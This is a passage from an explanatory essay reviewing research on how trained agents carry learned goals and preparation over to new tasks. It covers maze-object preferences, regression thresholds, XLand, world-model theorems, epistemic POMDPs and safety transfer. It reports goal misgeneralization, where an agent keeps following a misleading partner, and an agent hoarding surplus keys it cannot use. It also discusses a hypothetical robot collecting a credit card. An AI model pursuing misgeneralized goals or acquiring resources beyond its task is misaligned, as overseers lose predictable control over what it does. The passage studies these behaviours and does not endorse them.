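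The researchers trained twelve agents, each on a single object, for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of these agents on a second object for another 3 million steps, producing 96 more agents. The main analysis uses these 108 agents, none of which had faced a choice between two objects. The researchers trained another 190 agents with a distractor, an object that had no effect on reward.

To see what the agents would do in new situations, Brown and Young placed two objects in each maze. They used 24 objects, including some in a new colour or new shapes, and ran each agent for 100 episodes on each of the 276 possible pairs. They gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicts which object the agent will reach first. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's preference in 89.73% of the rest, averaged over all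 298 agents and excluding near-ties. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences between objects, even though training had never rewarded consistency.

In these preferences, shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the maze walls, the weakest. The preferences also reflected all of an agent's training. Agents that moved on to a second object still favoured the colour and shape of the first, even when the second had neither. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to favour that feature more strongly and learned less about the second object's other feature. For example, an agent that had learned to seek red diamonds could reach a red cross by following the colour, so it would learn little about crosses.

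Brown and Young also found that agents trained on more features pursued more objects. Every object has two features, so agents trained on two objects had encountered two, three or four different features. The average score rose with the number of features, although most agents still ignored most objects. Longer training may explain part of the increase, because every agent with three or four features had trained for two stages, while some agents with two features had trained for only one.

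They account for these patterns with a method called latent policy gradients. It represents an agent's values by ten hidden numbers, w, instead of modelling the network's 4.8 million parameters, and simulates how training would change w. A list φ marks each object's colour and shape, and the object's value to the agent is φ · Sw. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, controls how quickly they come to value each feature and how much learning about one feature affects the value they give another. The higher an object's value, the more likely the simulated agent is to reach it.

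The simulation raises the probability of reaching the training object step by step, as reinforcement learning would. It also includes a bonus for keeping some randomness, weighted by τ, which stops the value from growing indefinitely. Without distractors, the object's value settles at 1/τ. The effect on any other object φ′ is then

new value of φ′ = old value of φ′ + (1/τ − old value of φ) · K(φ′, φ) / K(φ, φ)

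where K(φ′, φ), calculated from S, measures how similar the two objects are as far as the agents' learning is concerned. Training on one object therefore raises the value of others in proportion to their similarity to it.

If all values start at zero and an agent trains on a red cross until it values the cross at 1, Brown and Young's fitted numbers give a blue cross a value of 0.63 and a red diamond 0.29. A green circle, which shares neither feature, gets about −0.05. The formula also explains why earlier training can limit how much value a new feature gains. An agent that has already learned to value a red diamond at 1 values a red cross at 0.42 before training on it. Only 0.58 is left to learn, so the cross shape gains less than it would have without the earlier training.

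The method predicted the agents' choices well. Its average error, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.151. Random guessing had an error of 0.368, and no method based on fixed scores could get below 0.092. When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than chance. What an agent had trained on mattered much more than the order of the stages. A version that ignored the order did almost as well as the full method, with an error of 0.153, while one that used only the last stage had an error of 0.204.

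The agents behaved as if they had learned goals that applied to new objects, as Krakovna and Kramar assume. But the findings count against their assumption that training picks at random from all compatible goals. If it did, an agent trained on a red cross would be as likely to favour green circles as blue crosses. Instead, the agents preferred objects similar to those they had been trained on.

The robot that is attached to its tools is the closest parallel for preparation. It might also pick up objects that look like fuses, and if it had become attached to many kinds of tool, it might pick up a wider range of things. However, the agents in the mazes were rewarded for reaching the objects themselves, so the experiment cannot show how a planner would treat a means to something else, such as a credit card. Brown and Young also used only one learning algorithm and one type of network, and trained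 each agent from only one random starting point. They attribute the preference for shape to the type of network.

### Money as an unfamiliar means

People's pursuit of money looks like a case of transfer in kind, because if natural selection was the training process, money was not among the training tasks. Lea and Webley (2006), in *Money as tool, money as drug*, ask how such a strong motive could have a biological basis. Money appeared only in the last 3,000 years or so, too recently for much genetic adaptation, and other animals have no obvious counterpart to the motive.

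Lea and Webley's two answers resemble the planner and the attached robot. According to Tool Theory, people want money only for what they can get with it. According to Drug Theory, money also triggers motives that evolved for other purposes, much as saccharin tastes sweet without providing sugar. Lea and Webley argue that Tool Theory cannot explain everything. They cite a brain-imaging experiment in which the prospect of an immediate payment activated areas associated with immediate reward, even though the payment was an online bookshop token and the goods would take days to arrive. They suggest that money draws on instincts for trading and playing with objects, but they accept that someone with enough ingenuity could stretch either theory to fit all the evidence.

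An obvious reply is that people learn about money during their own lives. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that money becomes rewarding because people receive it together with many other rewards. Gordon Allport argued that a motive can outlive the need that produced it. Researchers in the tradition of Jean Piaget describe how children learn to use money in stages. Lea and Webley themselves note that people from cultures without money quickly adopt it when they move to a culture that uses it. On this view, money was part of the training, and no transfer in kind took place.

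The reply is probably right about how individuals come to want money, but the comparison is still relevant because agents trained by meta-learning also learn within an episode. During a long call, a maintenance robot might discover that a credit card buys spare parts, even if no training task had involved credit cards. The comparison is much weaker for an agent that can't make such discoveries. Skinner's and Allport's accounts, which Lea and Webley class as versions of Drug Theory, also suggest how an attachment could form to something that was at first only a useful means.

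Earning more than one can use is closer to transfer in quantity. In *Overearning* (2013), Christopher Hsee and three colleagues had volunteers listen to pleasant piano music, which they could interrupt with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. Some had to press a button 20 times for each chocolate and others 120 times, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013). All of them knew they could not take leftovers home. The 20-press group earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, while the 120-press group earned 2.5. According to HuffPost, the 20-press group had predicted that they would eat 3.75, and both groups listened to the noise for about the same length of time.

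Hsee and colleagues conclude that people tend to work until they are tired, not until they have enough. The difference between these rules hardly shows at 120 presses per chocolate, where either leaves little or no surplus, but it is obvious at 20 presses. Working until tired may be a sensible habit in ordinary life, where people can usually keep what they do not consume. Chicago Booth Review quotes Hsee as saying that the result only suggests a possibility about real life.

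The habit was easy to interrupt. In another experiment, volunteers earned jokes and had to read them all within three minutes. The ideal number averaged 6.6. Volunteers earned 11.3 if left to themselves but only 6.9 if the researchers first asked how many they wanted, and those who were asked were happier. People also stopped earning and were happier when the researchers imposed a limit, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Retirement Game*.

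## How the number and spread of training tasks change what is learned

Brown and Young's maze agents carried their preferences over to new objects after training on only one or two objects. Developers often train agents on far more tasks, and the effect of the extra tasks is not obvious. More variety rules out some of the policies that would otherwise score equally well in training, which should keep the agent closer to what its developers rewarded. But variety may also lead a network to learn one general method instead of a separate answer for each task, and a general method may work on tasks that were not in training.

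Regression is a convenient problem for testing which happens. A network receives a series of examples, each an input and an output linked by a hidden rule, and has to predict the output for the next input. Each series has its own rule, so the rule is the task and the series is the episode. The network's weights stay fixed while it processes the examples, so it learns about the rule "in context", from the series itself. Because researchers choose the training rules, they can calculate, or at least bound, the Bayes-optimal prediction for those rules and check whether the network departs from it on rules that were not in training.

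These networks only make predictions. They don't acquire anything, give up anything to prepare, or affect what comes next. The experiments can test the general premise that a network trained on a limited range of tasks does not generalize beyond them, but they cannot show what an agent would do with tools or money.

### A network that stayed within its range

In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Rabinowitz (2019) trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one example to the next, to learn curves made of overlapping waves. In one experiment, the training curves contained only waves that complete three, four or five cycles across the range of inputs. The trained network quickly learned new curves of this kind, but when a curve contained waves of any other frequency, it did not fit those waves at all. It behaved much like a Bayes-optimal predictor that gives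 them zero probability. Every training episode used a new curve, so this limit came from the narrow range of frequencies rather than from too few tasks.

The networks failed more gradually in another experiment, where the output was proportional to the input and the tasks differed in the strength of that relationship. When Rabinowitz tested relationships stronger than 95% of those in training, the networks captured less and less of the strength as it increased. But they learned relationships weaker than any in training as fast as familiar ones. Training on stronger relationships raised the upper limit by about the same proportion. So a network can fail abruptly outside its training range, fail gradually or not fail at all, depending on the direction in which a new task differs from the old ones.

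### How many tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks. In their problem, each input x is a list of eight numbers, and the hidden rule is another list of eight, w. The output is

y = w · x + noise

where w · x means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. The researchers drew M rules at random from a normal distribution and trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on series of up to 16 examples from those rules. They then tested it on new rules from the same normal distribution.

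They compared the network with two estimators. One of them knows the list of M training rules and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better:

w_list = Σ_i p_i · w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i · x_j)² / 2σ²)

This is the Bayes-optimal estimator for the training tasks, so on average no network can beat it in training. The other estimator is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that is Bayes-optimal when any rule from the normal distribution could occur:

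w_ridge = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the example inputs, y contains their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose each rule is a single number, the training rules were 1 and 2, and the network is given one example with input 2 and output 8. Ridge regression estimates the rule as 16/4.25, or about 3.8. The list estimator gives 2, the closest training rule, and would never give a higher estimate however many such examples it received.

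With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved like the list estimator, predicting well on training rules and poorly on new ones. With more rules, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and it did much better than the list estimator on new rules but worse on the training rules.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network failed to learn the list because it had too little practice with each rule. They gave it more series per rule while keeping the rules the same. With between 2^10 and 2^14 rules (1,024 to 16,384), the extra practice made the network less like ridge regression, as expected. With 2^15 rules (32,768) or more, it made the network more like ridge regression. They therefore place the threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 rules. Doubling the number of series in each training step gave the same threshold as doubling the number of steps.

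A smaller network's threshold was between 2^11 and 2^12 rules, and training it four times as long did not change this. Below the threshold, the network usually approached ridge regression early in training and later moved back towards the list. Longer training can thus make a network keep more closely to its training tasks, but only if there are few enough of them.

The researchers also tested whether the transformer had only memorized a blurred version of the list. For comparison, they replaced each rule on the list with a small cloud of similar rules, choosing the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred list.

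The threshold also rose slowly as the rules became longer. It was roughly 2^14 rules with 8 numbers per rule, 2^15 with 16 and 2^16 with 32, although the volume of possible rules grows exponentially with rule length. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions less accurate. Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, while widening the standard network had no effect. Added capacity may therefore increase the number of training tasks a network needs before it generalizes beyond them, but only until the network reaches a certain size.

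Above the threshold, the network learned something more general than the list estimator, even though the list estimator had the better training score. Knowing what training rewards was therefore not enough to predict what the network learned. This matters for the behaviour claim because the result doesn't depend on a tie in training score, as the comparison of the four maintenance robots did. Raventós and colleagues suspect that the training process favours certain solutions, even without an explicit penalty such as weight decay.

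However, the new rules came from the same normal distribution as the training rules, and differed only in that they had not been used in training. This would be like the maintenance robot training in 30,000 buildings and then coping with one more, which is very different from discovering a use for a credit card.

### How widely the tasks are spread

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a region of tasks out of training. Each rule was a list of ten numbers, scaled to lie on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. They picked one point as the pole and drew training rules only from the cap around it, out to an angle φ. At φ = 90° the cap is half the sphere, and at 180° it is the whole sphere. They trained one transformer for each of twelve angles, from 15° to 180°, using series of 50 examples. They then tested the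 networks on rules from thin bands of the sphere at increasing distances from the pole.

With caps narrower than about 120°, the networks predicted well inside the cap and worse outside it. With wider caps, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. This threshold rose to about 135° when the outputs contained noise of variance 0.25, but stayed near 120° for networks with two, three or ten layers and for rules of different lengths, including rules of only three numbers. It was also about 135° for sorting inputs into two classes, and either 60° or 135° for a nonlinear rule, depending on how the researchers drew the rule's parameters.

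A Bayes-optimal estimator for the cap cannot do this. Its estimate is an average of the rules in the cap, weighted by how well they fit the examples. Goddard and colleagues conclude that this average must lie in the cap, although an average of points on a sphere usually falls inside the sphere. The estimate still cannot reach the opposite pole, because every rule in a 120° cap has a coordinate of at least cos 120° = −0.5 along the axis through the pole, and so does every average of such rules. The opposite pole has a coordinate of −1, so the estimate misses it by at least 0.5, and the average squared error of its predictions there is at least 0.25, no matter how many examples it sees. The trained networks had far smaller errors there, so they must have learned something other than the Bayes-optimal estimator for their training tasks.

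The threshold sounds like a much greater leap than it is. In ten dimensions, the part of a sphere at angle θ from the pole is proportional to sin⁸ θ, so nearly all of the sphere lies close to the equator. The share that a 120° cap leaves out is

∫ sin⁸ θ dθ from 0° to 60° / ∫ sin⁸ θ dθ from 0° to 180° = 0.0504 / 0.8590 ≈ 0.06

The cap therefore covers about 94% of the sphere, and the 135° cap needed with noise covers more than 99%. Most people would not describe training on 94% of all possible tasks as narrow.

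Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, though. The threshold was still near 120° in three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere. The missing tasks are also all in one place, and the opposite pole is 60° from the nearest training rule. Networks trained on a cap of only 45°, which covers less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere, did better near the opposite pole than the Bayes-optimal estimator, although they were far from perfect.

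Narrow training also had an advantage. With only a few examples, networks trained on caps of up to about 90° made better predictions inside their cap than ordinary least squares, a standard method that assumes nothing about which rules are likely. This is an example of the incentive claim in prediction, since training on a narrow range rewards a network for assuming that rules come from that range. The networks that worked on the whole sphere lacked this advantage.

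To see how spread interacts with number, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more networks, combining the twelve angles with ten numbers of rules, from 4 to 2,048, and repeating each combination four times. The networks fell into three groups:

| What the network learned | Performance on new rules inside the cap | Performance on rules far outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| The individual training rules | Poor | Poor |
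| A method for the cap | Good | Poor |
| A method for the whole sphere | Good | Good |

Networks trained on few rules were in the top group. Of the networks trained on many rules, those with a narrow cap were in the middle group and those with a wide cap were in the bottom one. The boundaries between groups ran diagonally across the chart of cap angle and number of rules, so the effect of adding rules depended on how widely they were spread. A few rules scattered over a wide cap could leave the network unable to handle new rules even from inside that cap. For the whole sphere, networks needed at most 2,048 rules, far fewer than the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found with eight numbers per rule. The two experiments differ in the length of the series and in how the researchers drew the rules, so neither threshold is universal.

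The advice to train on a narrow set of tasks is therefore ambiguous for a developer who wants an agent's preparation to stay modest. "Narrow" could mean few tasks or similar ones. These results suggest that a network could learn ten thousand versions of the same repair as a single skill that fails on other tasks. A smaller number of very different repairs might produce a more general method.

Every test rule was also a combination of training rules, because even a narrow cap of the sphere contains rules that point slightly in every direction of the space. Goddard and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which the test rules were at right angles to all the training rules, and the transformers failed. They also cite work that found transformers largely fail when the relationship between examples and outputs changes in kind, even after training on diverse tasks. For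 a robot that has only loaded tools, a credit card may be more like one of these cases than like a rule just outside the cap, but the geometry can't be used to measure how far a card is from a wrench.

### Agents that act

DeepMind made the best-known attempt to train an agent on a very wide range of tasks. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with movable objects, ramps and up to three players. Goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal is satisfied. The final agent trained on 700,000 different games.

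The researchers could not achieve this with reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks, because most tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. Their training program therefore kept changing the distribution by generating candidate tasks and using only those where the agent did better than random actions but still had room to improve. In a test partway through the project, removing this selection reduced performance by about 65%. The incentive claim still holds for such an agent, but P(θ) shifts during training in response to what the agent has learned, so a developer would need a record of the tasks used to know which demands training had rewarded.

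The agent earned at least some reward on every held-out test task that a person could have solved. Stooke and colleagues also built 42 test tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. In a further test, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, which the training program could never generate. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it, a route that no training episode had offered. The researchers say the agent may have been searching for a hidden ramp, or may just have had a habit of moving things around when stuck.

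In another test, the agent had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was close to both the black one and the yellow one, but the black and yellow ones were not close to each other. In this one case, it kept shuffling the cubes for most of a minute, apparently looking over the results, and stopped once the arrangement was right, although it could not observe its reward.

Most relevant to preparation, the agent tended to do things that are useful in general, even when they were not the best choice for the task at hand. For example, it would seek out another player to see what that player was doing, whatever its own goal was. This resembles the rule of keeping options open, applied to information. Training on a wide range of tasks may also have taught agents a kind of restraint. In a game where the agent could use either of two equally distant spheres and another player wanted one of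 them, agents with more training left that sphere alone more often, even though this did not necessarily increase their average reward.

These results mostly describe behaviour in selected tests and don't measure how much reward the agent loses by relying on general habits. XLand also tells the agent its goal at the start of each episode. The agent therefore has to prepare for an unfamiliar layout and unpredictable other agents, but not for a goal it doesn't yet know, and it cannot save anything for a later episode. The experiment shows that training on varied tasks can produce behaviour that works on unfamiliar ones, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent would stockpile.

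A more recent study suggests that what an agent carries over to new tasks does not increase steadily with the variety of its training. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an environment in which researchers can vary the layout, the individual tasks and the structure of the tasks separately. A small amount of diversity in training helped agents learn when they moved on to a sequence of new task distributions, but a large amount made them learn worse. These agents kept learning on the new tasks, so the result doesn't contradict the regression thresholds, which were found with fixed weights.

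### Knowing what money does and wanting it

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach the question from the other end and ask what an agent must have learned if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. By a world model they mean an estimate, for each action in each situation, of how likely each possible next situation is. They consider goals made up of several steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or goals that the agent can satisfy in either of two ways. Suppose that for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone who can observe how it responds to different goals can work out the probability P of each next situation with an error of at most

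√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a door opens half the time and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps.

The proof uses goals that make the agent choose between two options, one that works if the door opens often and one that works if it rarely opens. A competent agent's choice therefore shows how often the door opens, and repeating this with different cut-offs for "often" narrows down the probability. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate world models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as their average performance was good.

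Task length matters a great deal. The researchers also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals concerning only the immediate result of its next action without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities. Such an agent may have learned how its world works, but it doesn't need to have done so to be competent. For multi-step goals, the proof requires competence only at a small set of simple either-or goals. An agent that has mastered these in principle knows enough to plan for any other goal in the same environment.

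This weakens the hope that a modest selection of tasks will keep an agent ignorant of general-purpose means. If the accounts office is open and the robot can do long errands well throughout the building, its policy may already contain the information that a credit card leads to spare parts. But the theorem assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant and can get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't cover an office that stays locked. An agent that performs imperfectly may also have missed rare events altogether.

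An agent can have this kind of knowledge without a motive to act on it. The theorem's only assumption about the agent is that it usually succeeds at goals someone else gives it. Richens and colleagues note that the result shows that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. One robot might know exactly what the credit card can buy and leave it alone unless a repair calls for it, while another with the same knowledge might collect the card on the way to every job. If the goals set no deadline and the detour does not reduce the chance of success, both robots satisfy the theorem's assumption equally well.

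## How trained agents prepare when the demands change

Researchers have found that agents can prepare either too little or too much when the demands change after training. The incentive claim suggests they will prepare too little. Researchers have also found agents preparing too little when the demands stay the same and only the examples are new, which the incentive claim alone would not predict.

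### Precautions that training makes unnecessary

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. If the number of training zoos is limited, the robot can learn to read all of their maps perfectly. Following the map then works better than checking the windows in every training zoo, so reinforcement learning trains the robot to follow the map. It still does this in a new zoo, where it may misread the drawing. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would find the otters more often by checking the windows.

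The same thing could happen to the maintenance robot. Suppose every job comes with a handwritten sheet, and the robot has learned to read all the training sheets without error. At the earlier prices, it takes the matching tool and nets 8. Telephoning the ninth floor first costs 1 and would reduce this to 7, so training discourages it. If the robot reads only 70% of new sheets correctly in deployment, it nets 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 on average, while telephoning first would still net 7. Telephoning is worthwhile whenever the robot reads fewer than 90% of sheets correctly.

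Neither example involves a new demand. The reward for hedging disappears because the robot can tell its training tasks apart. An agent trained on only a few tasks can learn to recognise each one from incidental details and remember what each one required. It can therefore learn to hedge less than the full range of tasks would justify. Ghosh and colleagues note that with enough training zoos, the robot could learn to read maps in general, and trusting them would no longer be a mistake.

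The researchers tested the idea with pictures of clothing. The agent sees a picture and guesses which of ten labels fits it. It receives a reward of -1 for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has used 20 guesses. The researchers trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on new ones. If its first guess at a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until it ran out of guesses.

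Two modified agents scored the same as the original in training but did better on new pictures. After a first mistake, one guessed at random and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely. Suppose a new picture has a 64% chance of showing a shirt and a 36% chance of showing a coat. With up to 20 guesses, an agent that keeps guessing "shirt" makes 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 wrong guesses on average, while one that tries "coat" second makes 0.36. An agent without memory cannot keep track of its guesses, but it can choose at random each time. It does best when it chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of that label's chance of being correct, here a ratio of 0.8 to 0.6, and it then makes about 0.96 wrong guesses on average.

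### Uncertainty that remains after training

Ghosh and colleagues call the general problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters. "Epistemic" refers to the limits of the agent's knowledge. The map shows where the otters are, but an agent with limited training cannot be sure how to read it, so their location is effectively hidden from the agent.

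Let M be one complete account of how the world works, such as one way of matching maps to enclosures, and let D be the evidence available in training. Many different accounts fit D, and P(M | D) is the probability of each one given that evidence. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP draws one M from these probabilities, and the agent acts in that world without knowing which one it is. The value of a policy is

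J_new(π) = Σ_M P(M | D) · J_M(π)

where J_M(π) is the policy's expected reward if M is true. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this is the reward the policy can expect in deployment, provided the probabilities assigned before training were right. The formula has the same form as J, with possible worlds in place of training tasks. Uncertainty left over from training therefore calls for hedging in the same way as uncertainty about the next repair. Standard reinforcement learning ignores it and finds the best policy for a single M.

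That can be a serious mistake even if the chosen M is very likely true. Suppose an action gains 1 at each step in 99% of possible worlds and loses 200 in the rest. Always taking it is the best policy in 99% of worlds, but on average it loses about 1 per step. Choosing at random between the action and doing nothing loses only half as much.

The best policy may even consist of actions that are not the best in any single world. Suppose one lever gains 1 in world A and loses 2 in world B, another lever does the reverse, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each lever loses 0.5 on average, so an agent that cannot remember its results should pull neither, even though one of them is the right choice in each world. Similarly, money was the best preparation overall in the broader mix of repairs, but the matching tool was better for any known demand.

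An agent needs to randomize mainly where it is uncertain, so making it behave more randomly overall is not a general remedy. Suppose a path has ten forks in a row, and the otters are at the end of either the route that always turns left or the route that always turns right. An agent without memory should pick a side at random at the first fork and then keep to it, which succeeds in half of its attempts. If it also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each later fork, its success rate falls to 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%.

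The remedy that Ghosh and colleagues propose, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), estimates where that is by resampling the training tasks. It draws four new sets from the training levels, allowing repeats. If the original set has 200 levels and each new set is the same size, a new set contains about 127 different levels, so each leaves out levels that others include. LEEP trains one policy on each set and penalizes it for departing from a combined policy:

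π(a | s) = max_i π_i(a | s) / Σ_b max_i π_i(b | s)

Here π_i(a | s) is the probability that policy i takes action a in situation s. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four policies gives it, then rescales the results to sum to one. An action can therefore remain likely even if only one policy favours it. If all four would turn left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy. If three would turn left with probability 0.9 and the fourth would turn right with probability 0.9, the combined policy turns each way half the time, whereas a simple average would turn left 70% of the time.

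The researchers tested LEEP on four video games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically. They compared it with PPO, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, giving both the same amount of experience on 200 levels. On new levels, LEEP did clearly better in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about as well in BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, the PPO agent's score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. Four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP.

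These results support the diagnosis, although Ghosh and colleagues concede that a few resampled sets only crudely approximate the real uncertainty. The agents may also have scored higher because they spent less time stuck, rather than because they gathered more information.

An agent with a memory and clear evidence of its mistakes can still fail to check its information. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance. In training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied it and sometimes left partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following, losing reward at each stop, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could observe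 its rewards, so in principle it could have noticed the problem and explored for itself. Shah and colleagues found this behaviour in a system that other researchers had built to learn from demonstrations, not to show this failure.

### Why precautions transfer less well than the task

An agent rewarded for taking precautions in training may still not learn to adapt them to a new task. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) compares how well agents transfer the ability to do a task with how well they transfer the ability to do it safely. It defines safety as avoiding forbidden situations and coping with disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a phishing attack. Coping with disturbances resembles hedging, because a controller built for gusts may give up some performance in calm air.

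Their theorem concerns controllers, which are rules that turn the current state of a system into an action. The system is linear, and a task sets the penalty for each kind of deviation. Every task has an ordinary controller, which performs best on average, and a robust controller, which performs best against the worst disturbances of a given total size. The theorem compares how sharply the two controllers can change from one task to another, as measured by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in the controller to the change in the task. If the constant is large, two similar tasks may need very different controllers, so the controller learned for one may be a poor guide to the other.

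Under three technical conditions, the Lipschitz constant of the robust controller is at least a certain multiple of the ordinary controller's. The multiple can be arbitrarily large for systems that settle quickly on their own, but it can also be less than one, in which case the theorem does not show that robust control is harder to transfer. For example, if the other quantities in the formula equal 1, the multiple is 1 / (6a), where a is the largest share of a deviation that can persist to the next step without control. This is about 3.3 for a = 0.05 but falls below one when a exceeds 1/6. In simulations of randomly chosen systems, Slutzky and colleagues found a consistently higher constant for the robust controller, even where their theorem did not guarantee it.

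They then trained agents to imitate either a teacher that considered safety or one that ignored it. One group of agents learned linear control. Another learned to fly a simulated quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors, to a target position. One safe teacher there avoided forbidden regions, and another prepared for the worst force that might push the aircraft off course. Finally, a small Llama 3.2 language model learned how to handle customer records by imitating GPT-5.2, a much larger model. Its safe teacher would, for instance, warn the user about an invalid email address before going on.

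| Setting | What the teacher did | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, unlimited data | Ignored safety | 0 | 14.16 |
| Linear control, unlimited data | Prepared for disturbances | 0 | 1,265.53 |
| Linear control, limited data | Ignored safety | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Linear control, limited data | Prepared for disturbances | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
| Quadcopter | Ignored safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
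| Quadcopter | Avoided forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Prepared for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer records | Ignored safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer records | Followed safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The error is the distance between the agent's actions and the teacher's, so the numbers are comparable only within a setting. Agents imitated both kinds of teacher about equally well on the training tasks but were much worse at imitating the safe teachers on new tasks. On new tasks, the language model's error rose by 7% when it imitated the teacher that ignored safety and by 57% when it imitated the safe teacher.

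A larger error may not mean more accidents, because an agent can differ from its teacher harmlessly. The agents also learned by imitation, so they did not have to discover that precautions were worthwhile. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study agents that learn by interacting directly with an environment. Still, the result may help explain why suitable precautions can be hard to transfer. A robot that can fix leaks on the ninth floor may easily fix one on the third, but the right precautions also depend on what is beneath the pipe.

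Some of the safety rules for customer records required restraint, such as not saving personal information without notifying the user. If restraint transfers as poorly as precautions do, an agent that learned in training when to stop gathering something could still gather too much on a new task. The study did not measure how much agents gathered, but two experiments with simple games put agents in situations where they should have stopped.

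### Keys that open nothing

The zookeeper never needed to check the windows in training, so it had no reason to learn when checking would help. By contrast, the agent that Langosco and colleagues studied in a game of keys and chests never had enough keys in training.

In the game, an agent moves through a maze and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth one reward. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although there were only enough chests to use half of them. Sometimes it headed for the pictures in the corner of the screen that show the keys it already holds, and spent the rest of the episode trying to pick them up while chests remained closed.

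The detours reduced the agent's discounted reward only slightly. Training multiplied rewards by 0.999 for each step of delay, so a chest opened 100 steps late was still worth about 90% of its original value. More importantly, no training maze contained a key that the agent could not use. In the test for a single item of preparation, the value of one more key was positive throughout training, so J did not depend on what the agent would do with a surplus. A policy that takes every key could therefore earn the same reward as one that counts the chests first. The incentive claim still holds, since training rewarded the agent only for keys it could use, but the behaviour claim does not, at least for quantity.

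In Brown and Young's experiment, agents preferred objects similar to those they had been rewarded for reaching. The agent trained with keys had apparently learned to pursue them even though a key never brought a reward by itself, much as Allport thought people could come to value a means for its own sake.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was the easier goal to learn because it gave more frequent feedback than opening chests. This is plausible early in training, when an agent often picks up a key and then fails to reach a chest, but less convincing later. With twice as many chests as keys, an agent that plays a maze well opens one chest for every key it collects, so the two events are equally frequent. More frequent feedback might explain how the preference for keys began, but training might never have corrected it because there were no surplus keys.

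The agent may instead have learned the right priorities for the training mazes. When chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, it makes sense to look for keys and open chests along the way. Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour similarly, as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. An agent could follow such a rule without valuing keys for their own sake.

Faulty perception may also explain part of the behaviour. The agent learned from screen pixels, and its attempts to reach the pictures in the corner suggest that it did not reliably distinguish a key it held from one still in the maze. A robot that keeps returning to the store room because it can't see what is on its tray has a different fault from one that has learned to seek fuses for their own sake, even if both end up with forty fuses. Langosco and colleagues describe what the agent did but do not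 report how many surplus keys it took, so it is hard to say how much of the behaviour each explanation accounts for.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

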